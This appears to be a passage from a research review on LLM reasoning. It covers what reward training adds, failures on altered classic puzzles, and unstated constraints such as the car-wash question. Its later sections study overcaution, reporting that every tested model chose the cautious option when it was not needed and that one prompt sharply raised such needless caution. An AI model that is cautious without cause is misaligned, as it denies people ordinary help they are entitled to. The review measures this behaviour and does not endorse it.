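Yang measured how much of the gain from reward training came from problems the starting model could not solve. The study covered 20 published reward-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. None of them started from a base model, so the results provide little evidence about what reward training adds to base models.

Yang counts a problem as evidence of new knowledge only if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. If any attempt ran out of tokens, the problem is excluded, because the model might have solved it with more.

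Yang divides the rest of the change in pass@1 into two parts. If f is the share of attempts that a model finishes and r is the share of finished attempts that are right, then

finishing = (f_after − f_before) × r_after

reliability = f_before × (r_after − r_before)

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right, for a score of 64.8%. Of the 22.8-point gain, 21.6 points come from finishing more attempts and only 1.2 from getting a larger share of the finished attempts right.

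With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing attempts within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models made up most of that difference without further training. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its attempts at the limit used in training, and reliability rose in all 16.

The remaining part, which Yang calls reach, is the trained model's score on problems that meet the strict criterion, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction matters because either model can miss a problem by chance. On the main set of physics problems, only the trained model succeeded within eight attempts in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457. Reach did not exceed 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

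Yang then checked 144 physics cases where only the trained model had succeeded. Most of the apparent gains disappeared when the starting model got more attempts or when both models tried again. In others, the two answers differed only in form. In five of the 144 cases (3.5%), the starting model was wrong in substance every time.

The strict criterion leaves out some cases where training plausibly taught the model something new. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never solved but where it left some attempts unfinished. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models still solved fewer than half of those problems that the trained models got right. However, on 56 of 57 such problems that Yang checked, the starting model had written the decisive step in at least one of its attempts. Training therefore probably didn't add a new operation, although it could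 still have taught the model to combine that step with others.

Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-weight model how to set up hard physics problems, using methods such as hints and a teacher's solutions. Each method changed the model during training, but none that Yang could evaluate clearly beat ordinary reward training on new problems. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not raise it on the other hard problems. The training lasted at most 60 updates, so a longer run might have helped more with problems the model had not practiced.

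### What changes inside the network

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed internal features during reward training. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the network's activity at 13 stages, because autoencoders trained separately at each stage would number their features differently, making comparison difficult. Each feature then kept the same meaning, so they could subtract its average activity at the start from its average at the end.

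In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed much, mostly near the network's output. Those that grew stronger were active mainly at arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. The reward required the answer in a particular format, so Du and colleagues scored the format and the answer separately. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Used the required format |
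|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before training, with those features raised | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The score that the reward measured more than tripled, but most of that gain came from formatting. The share of right answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points, which is within sampling error. Another 2,000 steps of training raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

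Du and colleagues also tested whether reward training let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after reward training, and let the base model try each one 64 times. It solved all 29. But these problems were not very hard for the base model, which already solved them 23.5% of the time when sampling. The researchers had selected them because it failed when it always took its most probable token. The gain from longer training occurred in a different model, so this test doesn't show whether that gain was already within that model's ability.

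Worked examples in the prompt also narrowed the gap, but again much less on harder problems. On GSM8K, they raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reward training. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training.

One change was harder to imitate in the untrained model. Suppressing a small set of features related to arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but raising them in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. The features stayed active throughout a response in the trained model but gradually faded in the untrained one. Training may have taught the model to sustain a computation that it could already begin. That would be compatible with the view that training activates existing abilities, though a single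 cue could not easily have the same effect.

### Evidence that training extends what a model can solve

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the view that reward training only makes existing solutions more frequent in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights and applied reward training at different points during pretraining. After just 4 billion tokens, reward training could raise pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially.

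However, when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written solutions to the same questions before reward training, the reward training still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing, and that a model without it can discover new reasoning paths through reward training.

Fine-tuning cannot explain every case of narrowing, because Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also found that base models caught up when reward training came directly after the base stage. The number of attempts probably explains the disagreement better. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model was still well ahead at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts.

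Pass@32 can rise sharply without any new strategy. If training raises the use of a successful method from 0.5% to 10% of attempts, pass@32 goes from about 15% to 97%. But the base model already had the method and would have used it at least once in about 72% of batches of 256 attempts. To show that training added a strategy, researchers would need to give the early models many more attempts and read their rare successes.

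What the model had already learned also mattered. Direct reward training was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reward training, while making the model four times as large did not. Some runs on the earliest versions of the model failed to improve. Reward training evidently relied on abilities the model already had, though it could still have combined them in new ways.

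Longer training may extend a model's reach further. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues report that prolonged reward training on varied tasks let a model solve problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Yang's tests of a later version, ProRL v2, give this finding limited support. ProRL v2 produced two of the five physics successes that held up. If problems with unfinished attempts counted as unsolved, its reach would be 6.7 points, well above the other models'. But across the models in Yang's study, those trained for longer did not generally have greater reach.

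The DELTA benchmark (2025) tests a harder case, using families of programming problems that the starting model never solves in a large sample of attempts. When training began with help such as partial credit, accuracy in some runs stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost perfect. Partial credit may have gotten these models past the kind of barrier Li and Liu describe.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what their models saw at each stage of training and found that reward training raised pass@128 only on tasks slightly beyond what the model could already do reliably. To transfer a skill to a new context, the model also needed some exposure to that context in pretraining. Studies may disagree because their problems differ in difficulty. A model has nothing new to learn from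 problems that are too easy, and it produces no successes to reward on problems that are too hard.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that reward training can teach a model to combine old skills in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reward training on problems that combined them. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses a string, then f(g(cat)) is "ttaacc". The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including chains longer than any in its reward training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to another task whose separate operations the model knew but had never practised combining.

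The model is unlikely to have remembered these combinations from pretraining, because the researchers taught it the operations. Under the working definitions, though, this counts as acquisition only if the model without reward training still fails when told to work from the innermost operation outwards and write down each result.

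## Well-known puzzles with one rule changed

A changed-rule problem closely resembles one that appears often in training data, but with one rule, premise or condition altered so that the usual answer is wrong. To solve it, a model must override its prior, which means giving the answer that the stated rules require even though another answer starts out more probable. The altered condition always appears in the text. The next section covers puzzles that leave the decisive condition unstated, such as the car-wash question.

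*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) set the pattern for these tests by comparing how models did on tasks under the usual rules and under altered ones. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt, while one that relies on sums it has often seen will tend to answer 89. Models did substantially worse under the altered rules.

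### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) uses the original Monty Hall problem as a test case. A host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. The player may then keep the first door or switch to the remaining one. Switching is better because the first choice is right one time in three, and seeing a goat does not change that chance, since the host can reveal one whatever the player picked. The remaining door therefore hides the car two times in three.

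Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability*, reversed the answer by changing the prize. Their doors hide a car and two sheep, and the player wants one particular sheep because a billionaire would pay a lot for it. The player can recognise this "golden sheep", but the host doesn't know it is special. After the player picks a door, the host opens one of the others that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The player sees that this sheep is not the golden one. Should the player switch?

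The table shows what would happen on average in 600 games.

| Behind the player's first door | Games | Host reveals the ordinary sheep | Host reveals the golden sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Car | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The player has seen the ordinary sheep, which happens in 300 of the games. In 200 of those, the golden sheep is behind the first door, so the player should stay and will win two times in three.

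The familiar solution wrongly claims that the first door still has a one-in-three chance. In the original puzzle, the host always avoids the prize, so opening a door reveals nothing about the first choice. Here the host avoids only the car and could have revealed the golden sheep. The familiar argument should stop at the sentence where the player realises that the sheep is not the golden one, because that outcome was not guaranteed.

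Avena and colleagues, in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (2026), gave this problem to eight models, each with and without written reasoning. Several gave the usual answer, which is to switch. The problem was one of 20 that they chose or wrote to mislead intuition. In results from June 2026, the models averaged 59% on these 20 problems and 96% on 50 textbook exercises. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84% on the misleading problems. But those problems are also more complex than the textbook exercises, so misleading intuitions may explain only part of the gap.

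A closer comparison tested models on classic paradoxes and on versions with the same structure but a different story. Models were almost perfect on most of the classics, but their performance fell by over 20% on average when the story changed. Familiar wording therefore seems to help when the usual answer is right, but it led some models to the wrong answer in the reversed Monty Hall problem.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

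In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. They called the edited versions "unpuzzles".

One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, and each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would match.

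The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but its argument was that the recalculated remainders no longer ruled it out. That doesn't prove there is a way to do it. A grader who checks only the final answer would still mark the response correct.

The table shows results from August 2025 as percentages. The last three columns cover 64 problems with short answers that a program could check. Malek and colleagues also tested the trivial version of these problems in a new setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans.

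| Model | Original (97) | Trivial (97) | Original (64) | Trivial (64) | Trivial, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better when the same easy problem was put in a new setting, so the familiar wording caused some of the errors. The new setting closed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's gap on these problems but only a third of o1's. Part of the remaining gap may come from the puzzles' familiar structure, which the new setting did not change.

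People also checked the solutions for material from the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's.

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models on them. In one classic riddle, a condemned man can safely choose a room full of lions that have not eaten for three years, because the lions must be dead. In the variant, the lions have gone only three days without food, but one model still argued that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

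The best models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. In results published in October 2025, o3 scored 59.7% on the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

To find out where the reasoning failed, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o label each step in 50 solutions from the open models. About half the steps were sound. Among the faulty premises, 24% to 27% had too little evidence behind them, 21% to 23% were assumptions that the puzzle didn't support, and 18% to 22% misreported a clue. GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's only 71% of the time, so these differences are too small to show which kind of error was most common.

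The researchers also used a structured prompt to tell models to read the problem twice, list the given information, work step by step and check the answer against the question. They prohibited memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points on the open models, but the best of them, Qwen, still solved only 56.4% of the variants.

### Noticing a condition and then dropping it

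A model may give the usual answer because it didn't notice the change, or because it noticed but didn't follow it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these failures in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 variants of ten well-known puzzles.

In one variant of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial and decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, which restored the familiar puzzle, where the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model read the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

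Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the stated conditions into account. They then calculated accuracy among the responses that did:

accuracy after noticing = (responses that noticed and were correct) / (responses that noticed)

The table gives results on the puzzles from May 2025, in percent. "Thinking" means the model wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

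| Model | Noticed the conditions | Correct, all responses | Correct after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 84.2 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 96.3 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 89.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 79.7 | 52.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 94.1 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 94.1 | 65.6 | 69.4 |

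With thinking on, Qwen3-32B identified the conditions more often but solved little more than half as many puzzles as with thinking off. Its main problem was evidently failing to follow conditions it had identified. Thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so reasoning at length does not always have this effect. The puzzles also use only ten basic ideas, and a few of them could account for much of Qwen's drop.

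In the studies by Malek and Mukhopadhyay and their colleagues, reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones. But most of those comparisons were between different models, and the reasoning models were often newer. Jang and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, which better isolates the effect of thinking.

Shorter thinking is not a good general remedy. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens on altered AIME problems, its accuracy once it had noticed the change rose from 33% to 54%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered accuracy from 75% to 31%.

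### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Computer programs let researchers change a rule without ambiguity. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short programs and a complete set of rules for running them. The models had to work out the final value of every variable.

In one condition, familiar operators swapped meanings, so + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another, the operators kept their usual functions but were written with symbols from a rare ancient script. Both conditions require a model to use the supplied rules, but only the first conflicts with what it has learned about the symbols.

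Before the main test, the models matched formal rules with plain-language descriptions. Most did this almost perfectly, so trouble reading the notation cannot explain the results below. Those results are the percentage of short programs for which each model got every final value right.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 4 | 12 |
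| Llama-3.3-70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most models did worse with a familiar symbol that had a new meaning than with a symbol they had hardly ever seen. Asking Llama to reason step by step greatly improved its results with the usual meanings and with new symbols, but not with swapped meanings. The instruction apparently called up a procedure for running programs without changing how the model interpreted +.

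The way the rules were written also mattered. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, got 71% of the programs with exchanged meanings right under one set of rules, but only 7% under another set that broke each operation into smaller steps. With the usual meanings, it scored 98% under both sets.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled exchanged meanings well on short programs but not on very long ones. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings and 26% to 39% with exchanged ones, depending on how the rules were written. A small error rate could produce a drop of this size. These programs typically take about 190 steps to run, and an extra mistake on just 0.3% of steps would reduce 69% to

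0.69 × 0.997¹⁹⁰ ≈ 39%

So a model can follow the new rules almost all the time and still fail on most long programs.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

A model can also follow an unfamiliar rule correctly and then give the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found this with their Novel Operator Test, which gives invented names to operators that combine true and false values. DREM, for example, gives "true" when its two inputs match. ZENT gives "true" when exactly one input is true, as the standard operator XOR does. The prompt defines each operator in a table, and the model applies it up to ten times in a row.

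The operators' names made little difference. With five operations in a row, none of the five models did significantly better on XOR than on ZENT. GPT-4o scored 99.5% with both standard and invented names. Llama 3.1 70B had more trouble when the logic was unfamiliar. With eight operations, it scored 94.5% on standard operators and 96% on ZENT, but only 66.5% on the unfamiliar operators.

Some errors did come from familiar operators. When Claude Sonnet 4 applied DREM twice, it made 14 mistakes, and each matched the answer the ordinary operator AND would have given.

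With seven operations in a row, Claude made 31 errors in 450 problems. In all 31, its written steps correctly reached "true", but it then gave "false" as the final answer. Unfamiliar rules can't be the whole explanation, because eight of these errors involved the ordinary operator IF-THEN. The errors also nearly disappeared with eight operations.

Rao and colleagues then showed Claude each faulty solution in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times, so the right result was easy to read from the solution. But the question pointed directly to the last step, so we can't conclude a general request to recheck would have worked as well. In a separate run, a prompt that made Claude look up each operation in the table reduced its errors from 34 in 300 problems to none.

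### Typing errors, ambiguity and difficulty

A model that gives the usual answer to a changed puzzle may have treated the change as a mistake by the user. In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that some of them collide is 3/4. In a variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. One model wrote that it was reading this as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. The phrase is odd enough that a person might also take it for a mistake.

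Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the conditions as written. When the model noticed the change in an altered AIME problem, three versions of this hint raised its accuracy from 33% to between 38% and 45%, compared with 75% on the originals. Suspected typing errors may account for some of the failures, but probably not most. They are also unlikely to explain the failure on the chameleon puzzle, where 15 is as ordinary a number as 13.

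Ambiguous wording is a problem for some of the test questions. In one by Avena and colleagues, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". What is the chance that both are petunias? If Bob saw one particular plant, the answer is 50/100, or 1/2, which is the official solution. If Bob learned only that at least one was a petunia, it is

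(51 × 50) / (101 × 100 − 50 × 49) = 1/3

A model that answers 1/3 may have reasoned correctly about a different reading of the puzzle. The reversed Monty Hall problem is clearer because it specifies what the host knows and how the host chooses.

Some altered problems may also be harder than the originals. Comparing the chameleon puzzle with a version in a new setting helps rule this out for the unpuzzles, since the logic is the same in both. In the study by Jang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B also solved more of the altered puzzles with thinking off than on, so many of them were within its ability.

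A memory test gives further evidence against difficulty as the main cause. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asked them to continue the text word for word. When models remembered a riddle better, their odds of solving it were 1.43 times as high, but their odds of solving an altered version were 0.76 times as high. If the riddle were just difficult, we would not expect remembering it to have opposite effects on the two versions.

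### How people do on the same riddles

Fascendini and colleagues also compared models with people. In one of their riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

Nine models answered each riddle ten times with thinking off, and 100 people each answered three originals and three altered versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, from June 2026. The researchers accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid.

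| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Models tended to answer the altered riddles as if they contained tricks. People generally did not, but they tended to take the original riddles too literally. Results varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle, and its accuracy fell the least on the altered ones. Accuracy fell the most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

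Most of the people probably didn't know the original riddles, so the comparison does not show that people are better at overriding a familiar answer. The researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles and their solutions, then later give them the altered ones without warning. People also had unlimited time, while the models had to answer without a long chain of thought.

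### Which failures have disappeared

Recent models no longer make the old mistakes on many classic tests of human bias, as Avena and colleagues found when they repeated some of them. This may be partly because the tests and their solutions are now common in training data. Altered problems provide better evidence. By August 2025, o3 showed no drop on the 64 unpuzzles with short answers, though it lost 13 points on the full set of 97. Gemini 2.5 Pro could run short programs with swapped operators almost perfectly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most altered riddles even with thinking off.

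Other failures were still present in June 2026, including the wrong answers to the reversed Monty Hall problem and Claude Opus 4.6's large drop on altered riddles. Models have since improved. In November 2026, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles written by people, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and the older Opus 4.8 solved 62.9%. These puzzles had not been altered to make a familiar answer wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newer models can reject one. Testing the newer models on the matched riddles, with thinking off and on, would show whether the remaining failures come from the models themselves or mainly from making them answer quickly.

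## Unstated conditions and what prompt repairs achieve

Everyday questions, unlike the altered puzzles, often leave out the condition that makes the usual answer wrong. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, but the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive.

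To get an altered puzzle right, a model has to notice a stated condition and follow it. In the car-wash question, the model first has to work out the condition from the user's goal. It may fail because it doesn't know what washing a car requires, because it knows but doesn't think of it, or because it thinks of it and recommends walking anyway.

Stating the condition does not always help. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 500 everyday two-option questions in which the prompt stated the deciding constraint. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek-chat.

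In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the original question to 53 models and asked each for a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose driving. Over ten more runs, only five chose it every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving.

Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. A correct answer to this question therefore doesn't show that a model has accounted for where the car is.

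### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as described. In one, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel. The user gives the distance, walking speed and cost per trip, then asks how many trips it will take. A model avoids the trap if it points out that the sand would pour out of the funnel and does not go on to plan the trips. The requests contain six numbers on average, and models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more.

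The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of requests. Eight models scored below 30%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early in 71.1% of requests, refusing in 27.1% and complying in 44.0%. It therefore complied in about 62% of the cases where it noticed early, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues report a compliance rate of 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but their formula leaves out the cases in which the model noticed and refused.

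Wu and colleagues then returned to the cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied. The researchers removed the task and asked only about the physical fact behind it. The models gave a sound answer in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

This shows that the models had the knowledge, which is not very surprising because they had already mentioned the problem in these cases. Removing the task also left them with nothing to comply with, so a hint that kept the task is better evidence about behaviour. When a sentence before the request warned that it might be impossible, GLM-5.1 handled 98.8% of its earlier failures correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 handled 60.1%. Wu and colleagues did not repeat these tests on responses that had never mentioned the problem, where a gap in knowledge is more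 likely.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that models had failed. They tried each candidate request on one of four strong models, which were also among the 12 in the final test. If the model detected the trap too easily, they rewrote the request to hide it better.

The same requests can still show whether a prompt changes a model's behaviour. With a prompt to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, avoidance rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called every task impossible would score 100%.

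### How a model that is always cautious scores

Paired scoring deals with this by asking each question both with and without the constraint. Suppose a model always chooses the more cautious option, the one the constraint would require. The table shows its answers to two invented pairs of questions.

| Errand | Right answer | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car at a car wash 50 metres away | Drive | Drive | Yes |
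| Buy a gift card at the same car wash | Walk | Drive | No |
| Take a couch to a friend two streets away | Hire a van | Hire a van | Yes |
| Take a lamp to the same friend | Carry it | Hire a van | No |

This model would score 100% on a test that contained only the car and the couch. Under paired scoring, it gets neither pair right, because it never changes its answer when the constraint is removed.

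Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measure this with selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it does so when it doesn't. A perfect model scores 100 − 0 = 100 points. The model in the table scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a model that always chooses the convenient option or picks at random.

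### Ten models on matched pairs

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs. The two versions of a question differ by one small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", and by an average of a quarter of a word in length. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five people preferred the cautious action in one version and the convenient action in the other.

They sampled each model seven times on each version. The table gives the results from July 2026. The last column is the number of pairs in which the model's most common answer was right in both versions.

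| Model | Cautious when the constraint applies (%) | Cautious when it is absent (%) | Selectivity (points) | Pairs right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18.4 | 81.6 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 79.5 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 71.4 | 71 |
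| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 65.3 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 63.7 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 41 |

Every model was too cautious when the constraint was absent more often than it missed the constraint when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth because it chose the cautious option in 18.4% of the cases that did not need it. The people who rated the questions had a selectivity of 86.7 points, but this figure is inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

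None of the models behaves much like the always-cautious one, though. Even Llama 4 Scout was 41 points more likely to choose the cautious option when the constraint applied. The models respond to unstated constraints, but less reliably than the first column suggests.

The car-wash question belongs to the hardest group, in which something has to be at the destination. When the constraint applied, the ten models chose the cautious option an average of 73% of the time in this group, compared with 92% or more in the others. The rate was 47% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Llama 4 Scout, but 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model can miss the constraint on a car-wash question and be too cautious elsewhere.

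The same failure occurs with objects other than cars. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock to have a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on five questions of this kind. But Tang scored each question on its own, so a model that always chose to take the object along would have done well.

### A right answer from a weak habit

Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to walking and driving as answers, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of walking's probability to driving's, which is positive when walking is more probable and negative when driving is. The table shows two models at 10 metres.

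| Model | Getting coffee | Washing the car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −13.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

Qwen3-4B's preference for walking fell by about half when the errand changed from visiting a coffee shop to washing the car, but it still favoured walking by about 360,000 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving by about 8 to 1. Its preference moved much less, but it had only slightly favoured walking to the coffee shop, so a small shift was enough to reverse it. Qwen's probabilities may be more extreme in general, so the two shifts are not strictly comparable, but GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer evidently depended a good deal on its weak initial preference for walking.

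In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance along a similar curve for both errands. The need for the car mostly shifted that curve towards driving. If that need alone determined the car-wash answer, distance would have no effect on it.

### Prompt repairs under paired scoring

A prompt that makes a model more cautious on every question will raise its score on questions where caution is right. Li and colleagues therefore tested four prompts with four models on both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The table shows how each prompt changed DeepSeek R1's answers, in percentage points.

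| Instruction | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| List the conditions that the goal requires | +2.6 | +3.6 | −1.0 |
| Break the goal into steps or resources | +3.3 | −0.9 | +4.1 |
| Imagine that the most obvious resource is missing | −0.3 | +30.8 | −31.1 |

Listing conditions looks helpful in the first column, but it made the model slightly more cautious when caution was unwarranted. Imagining a missing resource hardly changed the answers when the constraint applied, so a test without pairs would have missed the harm it did. Only breaking the goal into steps helped, and it produced the only statistically reliable gain in the 12 planned comparisons, which covered the first three prompts on all four models.

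Most of the repairs had little benefit even before paired scoring subtracted the harm. Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100% when the constraint applied, so it could not improve. GPT-5.4 had room to improve, but the three main prompts each added only 0.4 points, so most of its errors on car-wash questions remained. The experiment used one wording of each prompt, and other wordings might do better. None of the prompts told models to ignore their prior knowledge, a repair that the next section discusses.

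Listing conditions had looked much better on an earlier set of 500 questions by the same researchers. It raised the share GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8% overall, but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied, which were the ones the prompt was supposed to help with. The earlier set is also a less reliable test, because most of its versions without the constraint changed other details too.

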